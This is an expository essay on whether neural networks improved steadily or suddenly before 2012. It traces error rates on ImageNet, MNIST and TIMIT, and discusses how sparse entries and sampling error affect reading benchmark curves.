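# Neural network results on small benchmarks before the deep learning breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012

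## Small benchmarks, neural networks and the question of continuity

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Most of today's artificial intelligence uses such networks, but they were out of favour for a long time. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall in a review for *Nature* that in the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given them up, and researchers in computer vision and speech recognition ignored them. Opinion changed in 2011 and 2012, when networks with many layers beat the established methods by wide margins on two well-known tests, one of conversational speech and one of photographs.

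Before the breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012, a fairly small group of researchers kept building neural networks and testing them on small public datasets of handwritten digits, speech sounds, object photographs, traffic signs, film ratings and text. The results were often good, but few outsiders noticed. They matter now because they bear on whether neural networks improved suddenly around 2012 or had been improving steadily for years while other methods held the records. Headlines alone can't settle this, because both histories could have produced the same ones.

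### Benchmarks, test sets and error rates

A benchmark is a fixed dataset, a task and a scoring rule used to compare methods. The dataset is divided into a training set, which contains examples with the right answers, and a test set. Developers can use the training set however they like, but only the finished program's score on the test set counts. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A program that had merely stored its training examples would get them all right and still be useless, so the informative examples are those it has not seen.

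Benchmarks owe some of their standing to research funders. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts how the American defence research agency DARPA began paying for shared speech data in 1986, when funders had grown wary of a field that often promised more than it delivered. A common test let them check the field's results. Researchers at first objected to two tests a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour.

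The error rate is the share of test examples that a method gets wrong. A method with a true error rate of 1% will make about 100 mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, but the random choice of test images typically moves the measured rate up or down by √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or a tenth of a percentage point. A gap between 0.9% and 0.8% is therefore weak evidence on its own that one method is better, though somewhat stronger if the two methods mostly fail on the same images. A gap of ten percentage points on a test set that size is too large to be explained by chance.

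Scoring rules differ from task to task. In speech recognition the usual measure is the word error rate, which counts substituted, missing and inserted words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. For photographs with a thousand possible labels, researchers often use the top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is not among the program's five guesses. An error of 5% on digits and an error of 5% on photographs are therefore hardly comparable. Even for a single task, according to *Datasets*, a claim of 95% accuracy has no definite meaning on its own, because the figure depends so heavily on which examples are in the test set.

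Researchers also reused test sets. Statistics textbooks advise using a test set only once, at the end, but researchers put theirs on the internet and ran programs on them thousands of times. Anyone who keeps whichever version of a program scores best on the test set will end up with a score that overstates how well it works on new data. Some contests avoid this by keeping the test labels secret.

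### How a neural network learns

Several groups independently discovered backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made it widely known in a four-page paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

Each unit in the network multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Unit j receives the total xⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢyᵢ from the units i below it, and its output is commonly yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)). For digit recognition, the units in the bottom layer hold the brightness of the pixels, and the top layer has ten units, one per digit. With random starting weights, the outputs are nonsense. The error E measures how bad they are and equals half the sum of the squared differences between each output y and the desired output d.

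Backpropagation uses the chain rule to calculate how the error changes with each of a network's many thousands of weights, working from the top layer down. Suppose an output unit gives 0.7 where the right answer is 1. The error changes with that output at a rate of y − d = −0.3. The squashing function has slope y(1 − y) = 0.21, so the error changes with the unit's total input at a rate of −0.3 × 0.21 = −0.063. If one of the connections into the unit carries a signal of 0.5, the error changes with that connection's weight at a rate of −0.063 × 0.5, or about −0.03, so raising the weight slightly will lower the error slightly. If the same connection has a weight of 2, it contributes −0.063 × 2 = −0.126 to the rate at which the error changes with the output of the unit below. Adding up these contributions over all the lower unit's outgoing connections gives the full rate for its output, and the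 calculation continues down from there. Once the program has the rate for every weight, it moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. It then repeats the process, usually on a few new examples.

Nobody specifies what the units in a neural network's middle layers should represent. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network on 100 of 104 facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, of the form "Colin has aunt so-and-so". One middle unit came to distinguish the English from the Italians, another tracked generation and another the branch of the family. The network also completed all four held-out facts correctly, which is a benchmark result of a sort, though on a very small test set.

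In the 1990s, many researchers worried that this downhill procedure would get stuck in a poor set of weights from which no small step led to improvement. The 1986 paper had already reported that this very rarely happened, and LeCun and his co-authors judged in 2015 that it is seldom a problem in large networks. The networks that did best on images when neural networks were unpopular were mostly convolutional. These apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image, so they have far fewer weights to set.

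From about 2006, many researchers also used unsupervised pretraining. They set a deep network's starting weights one layer at a time, using unlabelled data to train each layer to model the activity of the layer below, and then trained the whole network on labelled data. Pretraining helped most when labelled examples were scarce, and LeCun and colleagues later concluded that it was necessary only for small datasets.

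### Features designed by hand

Most people working on vision and speech instead designed measurements, or features, and passed those to a simple classifier. LeCun and his co-authors give an example of why raw pixels were not enough. Two photographs of a Samoyed in different poses can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background can look nearly identical. A simple classifier that adds up weighted pixel values cannot sort these photographs properly. Engineers therefore designed features that stay roughly the same when the pose or lighting changes but differ when the animal does.

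For example, the University of Tokyo's entry to a 2012 contest in labelling photographs computed four kinds of measurement over a dense grid of patches in each picture, according to the team's description, which ImageNet (2012) published with the results. One of them, called SIFT, summarises the directions of the edges in a patch. The system then condensed each kind of measurement into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that records how the patches in a picture differ from a typical mixture. It trained a separate classifier on each kind of vector and combined the scores. Oxford's entry followed much the same plan, with two Fisher vectors per picture, each about 135,000 numbers long. Speech recognisers were built in a similar way. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe the standard front end as "highly engineered"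 preprocessing, meant to discard whatever in the sound wave experts considered irrelevant, with a statistical model fitted to what was left.

These systems also learned, but mostly after people had decided what to measure. In a neural network on raw pixels, backpropagation adjusts the feature detectors and the final classifier together to reduce the same error. The drawback is that the network has many more weights to learn from the data.

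### The results of 2011 and 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million web photographs that paid online workers sorted into categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large convolutional network under the team name SuperVision. It won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up from Tokyo (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The year before, Seide, Li and Yu had used a deep network to cut the word error rate on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone calls, from 27.4% to 18.5% (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, 2011).

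Sources disagree about the ImageNet figure. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. With only the supplied pictures the team scored 16.4%, the figure that the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for 2012. A single network scored 18.2%. The margin was about eight points or more by any of these figures, and it could not have come from tuning on the test answers, because the organisers kept them secret.

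Six teams entered the classification task, and SuperVision's entry was the only neural network. The best entries of the next three teams had errors of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. That three groups with somewhat different hand-engineered systems finished within a point of one another suggests that their approach had little room left to improve, at least at the pace of a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, calls 2012 a turning point but records that Fisher-vector methods like theirs were still developing and performing strongly up to 2014.

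### Two curves on one benchmark

A benchmark's state-of-the-art curve shows the best published score at each date by any method, and its neural curve shows the best published score at each date by a neural network. Outsiders mostly see the state-of-the-art curve. *Datasets* gives the usual interpretation of that curve, in which a flat stretch may mean that progress has stalled and a discontinuous jump may mean that someone has made a breakthrough.

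An invented example shows how that reading can go wrong. Two camps work on the same benchmark for five years, with these error rates in per cent:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered methods | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
| Neural networks | 50 | 42 | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| Best score | 30 | 29 | 28 | 26 | 18 |

For three years the hand-engineered methods have the best score, which falls by one point a year. The crossover comes in year four, when the neural networks edge ahead, 26 against 27. In year five the best score drops by eight points. Anyone who had followed only the bottom row would have expected about 25, based on the old rate of one point a year, and would call 18 a jump. But the neural researchers had cut their error by eight points every year, including year five.

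If H(t) is the hand-engineered error and N(t) is the neural error, the best score is min(H(t), N(t)). N has no effect on the best score, however fast it falls, until it drops below H. After that, the best score falls at N's rate. The best score therefore bends sharply at the crossover even if both errors follow straight lines, as long as their slopes differ.

Now suppose that nobody enters a neural network until year five. The same network still has an error of 18%, but the best scores are now 30, 29, 28, 27 and 18, so the drop grows to nine points. A single published neural result can't show how neural error changed over time. The published record would be the same whether neural error had fallen steadily or stayed at 50% for four years and then fallen to 18% all at once.

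The real contest resembles this late-entry case more than the full table. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, so ImageNet's earlier results are mostly for hand-engineered methods. On the 2010 test pictures, whose labels were public, the contest's best error was 28.2%. Later work reduced it to 25.7%, and the Toronto network then reached 17.0%. There are no results on these pictures for the earlier neural networks that the Toronto network built on.

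After 2012 the best scores more or less all came from neural networks, and the error rate kept falling fast. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts the winning error at 6.7% in 2014, a drop of about five points a year from 16.4% in 2012. That rate is poor evidence of how fast neural networks improved before 2012, when only a few laboratories worked on them, because much of the vision community had switched to them by 2014.

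The example has two complications. The first is that whether progress looks smooth depends on the scale. An eight-point drop from 50% error is a 16% reduction, while the same drop from 26% is a 31% reduction, so a neural curve that is straight in percentage points speeds up when measured in proportions. The second is that a crossover can come from the data alone. Dotan and Milli sketch two methods, one of which does better with few training examples and the other with many. Moving from a small benchmark to a large one reverses their order, though neither method has changed. This could have happened in 2012, since the small image datasets of the 2000s held tens of thousands of labelled pictures and ImageNet's contest offered over a million.

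### Three readings

One interpretation is that neural networks improved smoothly, even though they overtook other methods suddenly. If so, earlier networks should show regular gains on the benchmarks they entered, and a network from, say, 2008, trained on ImageNet, should score between its predecessors and the 2012 winner. The winner resembled earlier networks in many ways, which supports this interpretation. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) describe the winner as basically the kind of network that LeCun and his collaborators had been developing for many years, with a few novelties.

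Alternatively, the neural curve itself may have bent, meaning that its rate of improvement changed for good, or leapt, meaning that it made one outsized step. The obvious possible causes are graphics processors and large labelled datasets. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation to perform well. Hinton co-signed both this statement and the one about family resemblance. The two are consistent, since an old design can improve suddenly when someone trains it on far more data with far more computing power. In an OpenAI analysis that Dotan and Milli reproduce, the computation behind notable training runs doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. These figures show a change in the growth of computation, but not whether the rate of improvement in error changed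 too.

The third possibility, which is hard to dismiss, is that the records are too sparse to show whether progress was continuous. This is partly because of low turnout, as at ImageNet, and perhaps partly because some results were never published. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that machine learning researchers justify a new method largely by beating the state of the art on a benchmark. If reviewers in the 2000s applied the same rule, a team that had cut its neural network's error from 42% to 34% while the best rival stood at 28% would have had a hard time publishing. The results most likely to be missing would then be those from before neural networks overtook their rivals. The answer could also differ by field, with a smooth curve for digits, for example, and a leap for photographs. Gains on a small benchmark do not automatically carry over to a large one, either. Hinton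 and colleagues note that in speech recognition, better scores on a small dataset do not necessarily bring better scores on tasks with large vocabularies.

Three kinds of evidence bear on these readings. Scores on public test sets show most directly how neural network performance changed over time, but researchers chose which results to report and could tune against the test set. Controlled experiments, which vary a network's depth or the amount of training data and hold the rest fixed, can show how much a given change affects the error rate, but not when the field would have made that change. Contests with hidden test sets remove the concern about tuning and compare rival methods at the same time, though their results depend on who entered.

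Later retests can use new test data to check whether years of gains on an old test set were real, or retrain an old network on a newer benchmark to get a score that nobody recorded at the time. Retraining is about as close as one can get to entering the missing networks of years one to four. Statistical reconstructions estimate how far an improvement exceeded the earlier trend, if there are enough data points to establish a trend and the analyst has chosen a scale. Testimony from the people involved helps with what scores leave out, such as who knew about the small-benchmark results and what they expected to follow. Much of it comes from the winning side and was written after 2012, so documents from before the outcome was known deserve more weight.

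## Handwritten digit error rates on MNIST, 1998 to 2012

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A program must name the digit in each test image, and each mistake adds 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. MNIST is a good first benchmark for tracing how neural network results changed over time, because researchers tested neural networks on it from the beginning and kept doing so.

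In *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe building MNIST from two sets of digits collected by NIST, the American standards institute, one from Census Bureau employees and the other from high-school students. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, but the employees wrote much more neatly, so a program's score would have depended heavily on which set it had trained on. LeCun and his co-authors therefore mixed the two sources equally in both the training and test sets, and made sure that no writer contributed to both. They also scaled and centred every digit so that programs did not have to locate it. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, puts the human error rate at about 0.2%, though nobody had measured it on the whole test set.

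### LeNet-5 and the support vector machines

In 1998 LeCun's group at AT&T compared many methods on MNIST. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, got 12% of the digits wrong. A method that looked up the most similar training images got 5% wrong, and the group's convolutional network, LeNet-5, got 0.95% wrong.

The first layer of LeNet-5 has six filters, each covering a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A filter has 25 weights and one added constant, and the network applies it at 784 positions to map where some pattern, such as the end of a stroke, occurs. The layer therefore has 122,304 connections but only 156 adjustable numbers. The second layer averages each map over blocks of 2 by 2, which blurs the exact position of each pattern, so shifting a digit slightly has little effect on later layers. The next two layers filter and average again, using 16 maps that combine patterns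 from the first round, and three more layers classify the digit. The whole network has about 60,000 weights and took two to three days to train on a 200 MHz processor.

The group suspected that more training data would help, so it added 540,000 distorted copies of the training digits, randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed and slanted. Mistakes fell from 95 to 82. The lowest error rate, 0.7%, came from three copies of a smaller network, LeNet-4, combined by a method called boosting. The second copy trained on a set of digits, half of which the first had misclassified. The third trained on digits that the first two classified differently. The system then added the three copies' outputs together.

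The main rival to neural networks was the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Those nearest examples, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary. A basic version had an error rate of 1.4% on MNIST. In 2002 researchers at Caltech and the Max Planck Institute reached 0.56%, taking the record from neural networks for about a year. They first straightened slanted digits. Then, using a method Keysers describes, they trained a machine, kept only its support vectors, made 13 versions of each by shifting it up to two pixels, and trained a second machine on those versions.

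### Elastic distortions

Shifting, scaling and slanting move all the pixels of a digit together, but real handwriting also varies locally, as when a loop bulges or a stroke wobbles. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) introduced "elastic distortions", meant to imitate small uncontrolled movements of the hand muscles.

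For every pixel, the program draws two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for a horizontal displacement and one for a vertical. It then replaces each displacement with a weighted average of the displacements around it, using weights that follow a bell curve with a width of σ pixels. The averaging makes neighbouring pixels move almost together, so that the image is not merely roughened, while distant pixels still move independently. Because positive and negative numbers partly cancel, averaging also shrinks the displacements, so the program multiplies them all by a constant α. A very small σ produces noise, and a very large one shifts the whole digit. Simard and his colleagues got their best results with σ = 4 and α = 34, which by a rough calculation moves a typical pixel about 1.4 pixels sideways and as much up or down.

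The displaced position usually falls between pixels. Suppose a pixel's displacement is 1.75 to the right and 0.5 down, and the four original pixels around that point have grey levels 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower. Three quarters of the way from 3 to 7 is 6, and three quarters of the way from 5 to 9 is 8. Halfway between 6 and 8 is 7, which becomes the pixel's new grey level.

Simard and colleagues trained the same networks with different distortions of the digits. A plain network with one middle layer of 800 units had an error of 1.6% with no distortions, 1.1% with simple ones such as shifts and rotations, and 0.7% with elastic distortions. A convolutional network's error fell from 0.6% to 0.4% when elastic distortions replaced the simpler ones. They chose their settings using 10,000 held-out training digits, not the test set. Keysers, who obtained the convolutional network's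 individual answers from Simard, gives its record error more exactly as 0.42%.

Distorted copies are not as good as new handwriting. Keysers cites a rule of thumb for character recognition that ten times as much training data roughly halves the error. He estimates that the elastic method produced about 1,000 versions of each digit, which by that rule should have cut the plain network's error to an eighth, or 0.2%, but the error fell only to 0.7%. Still, the copies did not have to be collected, and neural networks could use any number of them, because they learn in repeated passes and can be trained on new distortions in each one. Keysers thought this was the neural network's only advantage over its rivals, and a slight one. A support vector machine from Hitachi had matched the network's 0.42% error through careful preprocessing.

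### The record to 2012

Later records all came from neural networks trained on distorted digits. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, 2006) reported an error rate of 0.39% for a larger relative of LeNet-5 whose first layer was pretrained without labels. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reported 0.35% for a network with no convolution or pretraining, trained on a graphics processor. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks.

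The following table compares these results with some obtained without distorted copies. Most of the figures come from the list that LeCun and colleagues kept on the MNIST website.

| Year | System | Error with distorted copies (%) | Error without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1998 | Three boosted LeNet-4 networks | 0.7 | – |
| 2002 | Support vector machine with shifted examples | 0.56 | – |
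| 2003 | Convolutional network, elastic distortions | 0.42 | – |
| 2006 | Deep belief network | – | 1.25 |
| 2006 | Larger convolutional network, pretrained | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 2009 | Convolutional network, pretrained | – | 0.53 |
| 2010 | Plain network on a graphics processor | 0.35 | – |
| 2011 | Committee of 7 convolutional networks | 0.27 | – |
| 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23 | – |

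Neural networks led on MNIST in 1998, fell behind in 2002, and led again or at least tied from 2003. The state-of-the-art curve and the neural network curve are therefore nearly the same. Unlike in the invented example, there was no long period in which networks improved unnoticed because another method was better. The missing entries that make ImageNet so hard to interpret are not a problem here.

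### Results without distortions

The deep belief network's 1.25% error rate in 2006 was higher than the 0.42% that neural networks had reached three years earlier. Hinton's group in Toronto built the network by pretraining its layers one at a time. *A Preliminary Review of Influential Works in Data-Driven Discovery* (Stalzer and Mentzel, 2015) reports that the deep belief network beat the other standard techniques, the best of which was a support vector machine at 1.4%. It also reports that ordinary networks trained on slightly perturbed digits had achieved error rates as low as 0.4%.

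The deep belief network's 1.25% was the best result among methods that ignore the layout of an image. LeNet-5, a convolutional network, had scored 0.95% eight years earlier, even without distortions. Scrambling the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way would not affect the score of a support vector machine or a plain network, but a convolutional network would lose the benefit of its small local filters. So it is fairest to compare the deep belief network with other methods that ignore layout.

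Listing famous neural network results by date is misleading if these differences are ignored. The error rates are 0.95% in 1998, 0.42% in 2003, 1.25% in 2006 and 0.35% in 2010, so error appears to triple and then fall sharply. Starting in 2006 is more misleading, because error then appears to fall by 72% in four years. Among networks trained with distortions, it fell by about a tenth over the same period, from 0.39% to 0.35%.

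Simard and colleagues mistakenly list 1.6% as the 1998 error rate of a plain network trained on distorted digits. The MNIST website gives 1.6% as the error rate for straightened digits, and 3.6% and 3.8% for plain networks trained on distorted ones. Simard and colleagues' own plain network had an error rate of 1.1% with the same general kind of distortion, so the error rate fell by close to 70% in five years, rather than the roughly one third their comparison implies.

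Plain networks trained without distortions also improved a lot over the same years. In 1998 a network with 1,000 middle units had an error rate of 4.5%. In 2003 Simard's network, which had a similar design and 800 middle units, reached 1.6%, or 290 fewer mistakes. Simard and his co-authors suggested two reasons for the improvement. Computers had become about 30 times faster, which allowed hundreds of passes through the data, and the team used a different measure of error that made training quicker. The result didn't affect the record because convolutional networks were already well ahead. It is probably the clearest case on MNIST of progress in neural networks that the best score didn't show.

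The error rate of convolutional networks trained without distorted images fell from 0.95% in 1998 to 0.60% in 2006 and 0.53% in 2009. Much of the improvement came from larger networks. Ranzato and colleagues used 50 feature maps in the first stage, compared with six in LeNet-5, and their network had an error rate of 0.7% even with random starting weights. Pretraining removed only about ten more mistakes.

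### Sampling error

Most of the later records differ by only a handful of test digits. A system with a true error rate of 0.4% would make an average of 40 mistakes in 10,000 digits, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.004 × 0.996), or about 6.3, so a system that made 40 on MNIST could easily have made 34 or 46 on another test set of the same kind. LeCun and colleagues had assembled 60,000 test digits but put only 10,000 on the website. Using all 60,000 would have reduced the standard deviation of the error rate from 0.063 to 0.026 percentage points.

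Two systems tested on the same digits can be compared somewhat more precisely by counting only the digits that exactly one of them misreads. If one system alone misreads b digits and the other alone misreads c, the gap is b − c, and chance typically moves it by about √(b + c). In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues called their 0.35% error rate "significantly better" than the earlier 0.39% and 0.40%. The gap to 0.39% is four digits. The evidence for their claim is strongest if the older network also misread all 35 digits that theirs did, so that the two networks differed on only four digits and theirs was right on all of them. Even then, if the networks were equally accurate, all four differences would favour the newer one by chance one time in 16, which misses the usual one-in-20 standard.

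Keysers tested four leading systems by drawing many random resamples of the test digits and counting how often one system beat another. The 2003 network beat the 2002 support vector machine, which had made 14 more mistakes, in 96% of resamples. It beat an image-matching method, which had made 12 more mistakes, in 92%, just short of the conventional threshold. The same gap could produce very different probabilities, depending on how far the two systems' mistakes overlapped. With a gap of seven digits, the support vector machine had only a 60% chance of being better than a method based on matching outlines, while a hypothetical vote among all four systems had a 94% chance of being better than the network alone.

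LeNet-5's developers suggested that differences above 0.1 percentage points, or ten test digits, might count as significant. The six records after boosted LeNet-4 improved on their predecessors by 14, 14, 3, 4, 8 and 4 digits, so only the first two, set in 2002 and 2003, exceeded that threshold.

Error rates also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Cireşan and colleagues published the scores of all 35 networks in their 2012 committee. Five networks of identical design, trained on identically prepared digits from different random starting weights, made 29, 36, 41, 43 and 50 mistakes. Across the whole committee, the count ranged from 29, which would have broken the 2010 record, to 59, which was more than the support vector machine of 2002 made.

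### The plateau near 0.4%

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of both the 2010 and 2012 papers, later said that the MNIST record had hovered around 0.4% for almost a decade before the committee improved it dramatically. He was roughly right about the plateau. The record fell from 0.42% in 2003 to 0.35% in 2010, a difference of seven errors, and then by another 12 errors by 2012.

The error rate with distortions fell from 0.70% in 1998 to 0.42% in 2003, changed little until 2010, and then fell to 0.23% in 2012. From 2010 to 2012 it fell by about 0.06 percentage points a year, roughly as fast as from 1998 to 2003. In proportional terms, the last drop was the steepest, at about 19% a year, compared with 10% from 1998 to 2003 and under 3% from 2003 to 2010. It therefore stands out on a logarithmic graph but not on an ordinary one. Proportional change is a reasonable measure when so few mistakes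 are left.

The error rates of convolutional networks trained without distortions seem to fall more smoothly. The decline is gentle on an ordinary graph, slowing a little after 2006, and close to a straight line on a logarithmic one, at about 6% a year to 2006 and 4% a year after that. But there are only three results, and the MNIST website lists no such network between 1998 and 2006, so most of the improvement could have come in any one of those years.

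Even for the results with distortions, the error counts alone don't establish a plateau followed by a jump. If the error rate had fallen by a constant 7.6% a year, from 0.70% in 1998 to 0.23% in 2012, there would have been 47 mistakes in 2003, 37 in 2006 and 27 in 2010. The actual numbers were 42, 39 and 35. The largest discrepancy, in 2010, is about one and a half standard deviations. This is a lenient test, because every system was tested on the same digits, so they shared some of the chance variation.

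In 2012, Cireşan and colleagues built a committee of 35 networks. They rescaled the digits to six widths, kept the originals as a seventh version, trained five networks on each version and averaged the outputs. The individual networks had an average error rate of 0.44%, slightly worse than Simard's single network of 2003. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error rate of 0.52%, so the gain came from averaging and not from the extra versions of the data. The best single networks listed on the MNIST website had an error rate of 0.35% in both 2010 and 2011.

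Averaging networks was an old idea, and boosted LeNet-4 had already combined three. Using 35 mostly required more computing power. Each network took almost 14 hours to train on a graphics processor, so training all 35 on one machine took about 20 days. Based on the team's estimate of the speed-up, an ordinary processor would have needed nearly three years at best. Neural network error rates fell faster at the end of the period mainly because researchers could train and average many networks. Individual networks had barely improved since 2003, at least on MNIST.

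*The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, and describes the benchmark as essentially solved. This error rate of about 0.13% is below the estimated human rate of 0.2%, but some of the test digits have no clear right answer. Keysers gives the example of a digit labelled 9 that he would prefer a program to read as a 4.

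## Phone recognition on TIMIT from recurrent networks to deep belief networks

TIMIT is a collection of recordings of Americans reading sentences aloud, named after Texas Instruments and MIT and released in December 1988. It contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, about 5.4 hours of speech, and annotators marked by hand where each speech sound, or phone, begins and ends. A program has to turn each recording into the right string of phones. Neural networks led early on TIMIT, lost the lead and regained it years later, whereas on MNIST they held or shared the record almost throughout. Their improvement on TIMIT could therefore have gone unnoticed during the years they were behind.

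*Phone Recognition on the TIMIT Database* (Lopes and Perdigão, 2011) surveys two decades of results. The usual training set has 3,696 sentences from 462 speakers, or just over three hours of speech. The complete test set has 1,344 sentences from 168 other speakers, but many researchers report results on a smaller "core" test set of 192 sentences from 24 speakers, or about ten minutes. Researchers usually leave out the two sentences that every speaker read, because a program could memorize them.

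The transcripts use 61 phones, which researchers merge into 39 for scoring. For example, the "sh" in "she" and the "zh" in "azure" count as the same phone. The phone error rate works like the word error rate, with phones in place of words. If the transcript of "cat" is k-ae-t and the program outputs k-eh-t-s, it has made one substitution and one insertion. Dividing these two errors by the three phones in the transcript gives an error rate of 67%.

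The core test set contains 7,333 phones, according to Mohamed, Yu and Deng in *Investigation of Full-Sequence Training of Deep Belief Networks for Speech Recognition*. An error rate of 23% therefore has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one speaker with an unusual voice can cause many mistakes.

### Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures

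The standard recogniser cut the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. It typically reduced each frame to 39 numbers, of which 13 described the sound's energy and spectrum and 26 described how those 13 were changing.

A hidden Markov model treats each phone as a chain of states, usually three, for roughly its beginning, middle and end. At each new frame the speaker either stays in the same state or moves to another. The recogniser receives only the frame's 39 numbers, x, and not the state, so it has to estimate how likely each state s is to produce them. A Gaussian mixture estimates this as p(x | s) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²), a weighted sum of bell curves, each centred on one typical way of producing that part of the phone.

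A procedure called Viterbi decoding then finds the most probable path through the states for the whole sentence. For each frame t and state s, it keeps the score of the best path that ends there:

δₜ(s) = log p(xₜ | s) + maxᵣ [δₜ₋₁(r) + log a(r, s)]

Here a(r, s) is the probability of moving from state r to state s. At the last frame, the decoder picks the highest score and traces that path back to the start. The probabilities of moving between phones come partly from a simple language model of how often one phone follows another. If one frame in the middle of an "s" sounds like a "z", the decoder will usually keep the "s", because switching to "z" and back lowers the score more than one poor match does.

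Hinton and colleagues point out that a mixture with enough bell curves can fit any distribution and is fairly easy to train. Its weaknesses were also well known. The model treats neighbouring frames as independent once the state is known, although they overlap and usually sound alike. Each bell curve also learns mainly from the small share of the data near its centre, so a model with very many of them has little data for each.

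### Recurrent networks in the 1990s

A neural network can replace the Gaussian mixtures while the rest of the recogniser stays the same. *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) gives the statistical justification. A network trained to identify the state from the sound learns to estimate p(s | x), the probability of each state given the sound. The decoder needs p(x | s), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(s | x)/p(s), so the recogniser divides each network output by the frequency of that state.

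The strongest neural results on TIMIT in the early 1990s came from Cambridge. *Phoneme Recognition from the TIMIT Database Using Recurrent Error Propagation Networks* (Robinson and Fallside, 1990) reported an error rate of 31.1% on the 39 phones. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity at one frame back in at the next, so earlier sounds can affect how it classifies the current one. Eighteen months later, *Several Improvements to a Recurrent Error Propagation Network Phone Recognition System* (Robinson, 1991) reported cutting the error from 30.2% to 25.0% through modest changes such as adding voicing information, retraining on the complete training set and estimating the Markov models better.

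Later authors usually date this system to 1994, when Robinson (1994) described it in a journal article, *An application of recurrent nets to phone probability estimation*. Lopes and Perdigão's survey gives its error as 25.0% on the complete test set and 26.1% on the core set. But 25.0% is also the 1991 figure, and the 30.2% from which Robinson started matches the survey's figure for the older network on the complete set. When Robinson (1993) released the program to other researchers in *recnet-1.0*, he quoted an error of 30.7% on all 61 phones, also the same as in 1991. The network had therefore probably reached 26.1% on the core set by September 1991, so a trend line that starts with this result in 1994 dates it about three years too late.

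Robinson believed in 1993 that his TIMIT results were the best reported. The survey's list supports him, since the best Gaussian-mixture system on the complete test set that year had an error of 27.1%. He did less well at recognising words. On Resource Management, a larger DARPA benchmark, his system got about 5% wrong, while the best conventional systems got 3% to 4% wrong. Those systems used triphones, which model each phone separately depending on its neighbours. These weaker word results, and the fact that Robinson's group was already working on the much larger *Wall Street Journal* dataset by 1993, may explain why neural results on TIMIT are so scarce for the rest of the decade.

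Conventional methods took the lead on the core test set in 1998. One triphone system reached a phone error rate of 25.6%, and researchers at MIT reached 24.4% by combining "heterogeneous classifiers". Some of these classifiers specialised in one group of phones, such as vowels or nasals, and used measurements suited to that group. The MIT result remained the best on the core set for 11 years.

### The deep belief network of 2009

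*Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, reported an error of 23.0% in December 2009. Like the Cambridge group, they kept the Markov model and replaced the mixtures with a neural network, but theirs was not recurrent. Its input was 11 consecutive frames, which covered about an eighth of a second and contained 429 numbers. The network had four layers of 2,048 units, then a layer of 128 units, and finally 183 outputs, one for each of the three states of the 61 phones. The outputs gave the probability of each state at the middle frame. The window moved through the sentence one frame at a time, and a Viterbi decoder then turned the probabilities into a string of phones.

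This network had about 13.7 million weights, but the training set had only about 1.1 million frames, so the network could fit the training data closely and do badly on new speakers. The team pretrained the network's layers as a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines before using backpropagation. The narrow layer also seems to have helped, since the error was 23.7% when that layer had 2,048 units like the rest.

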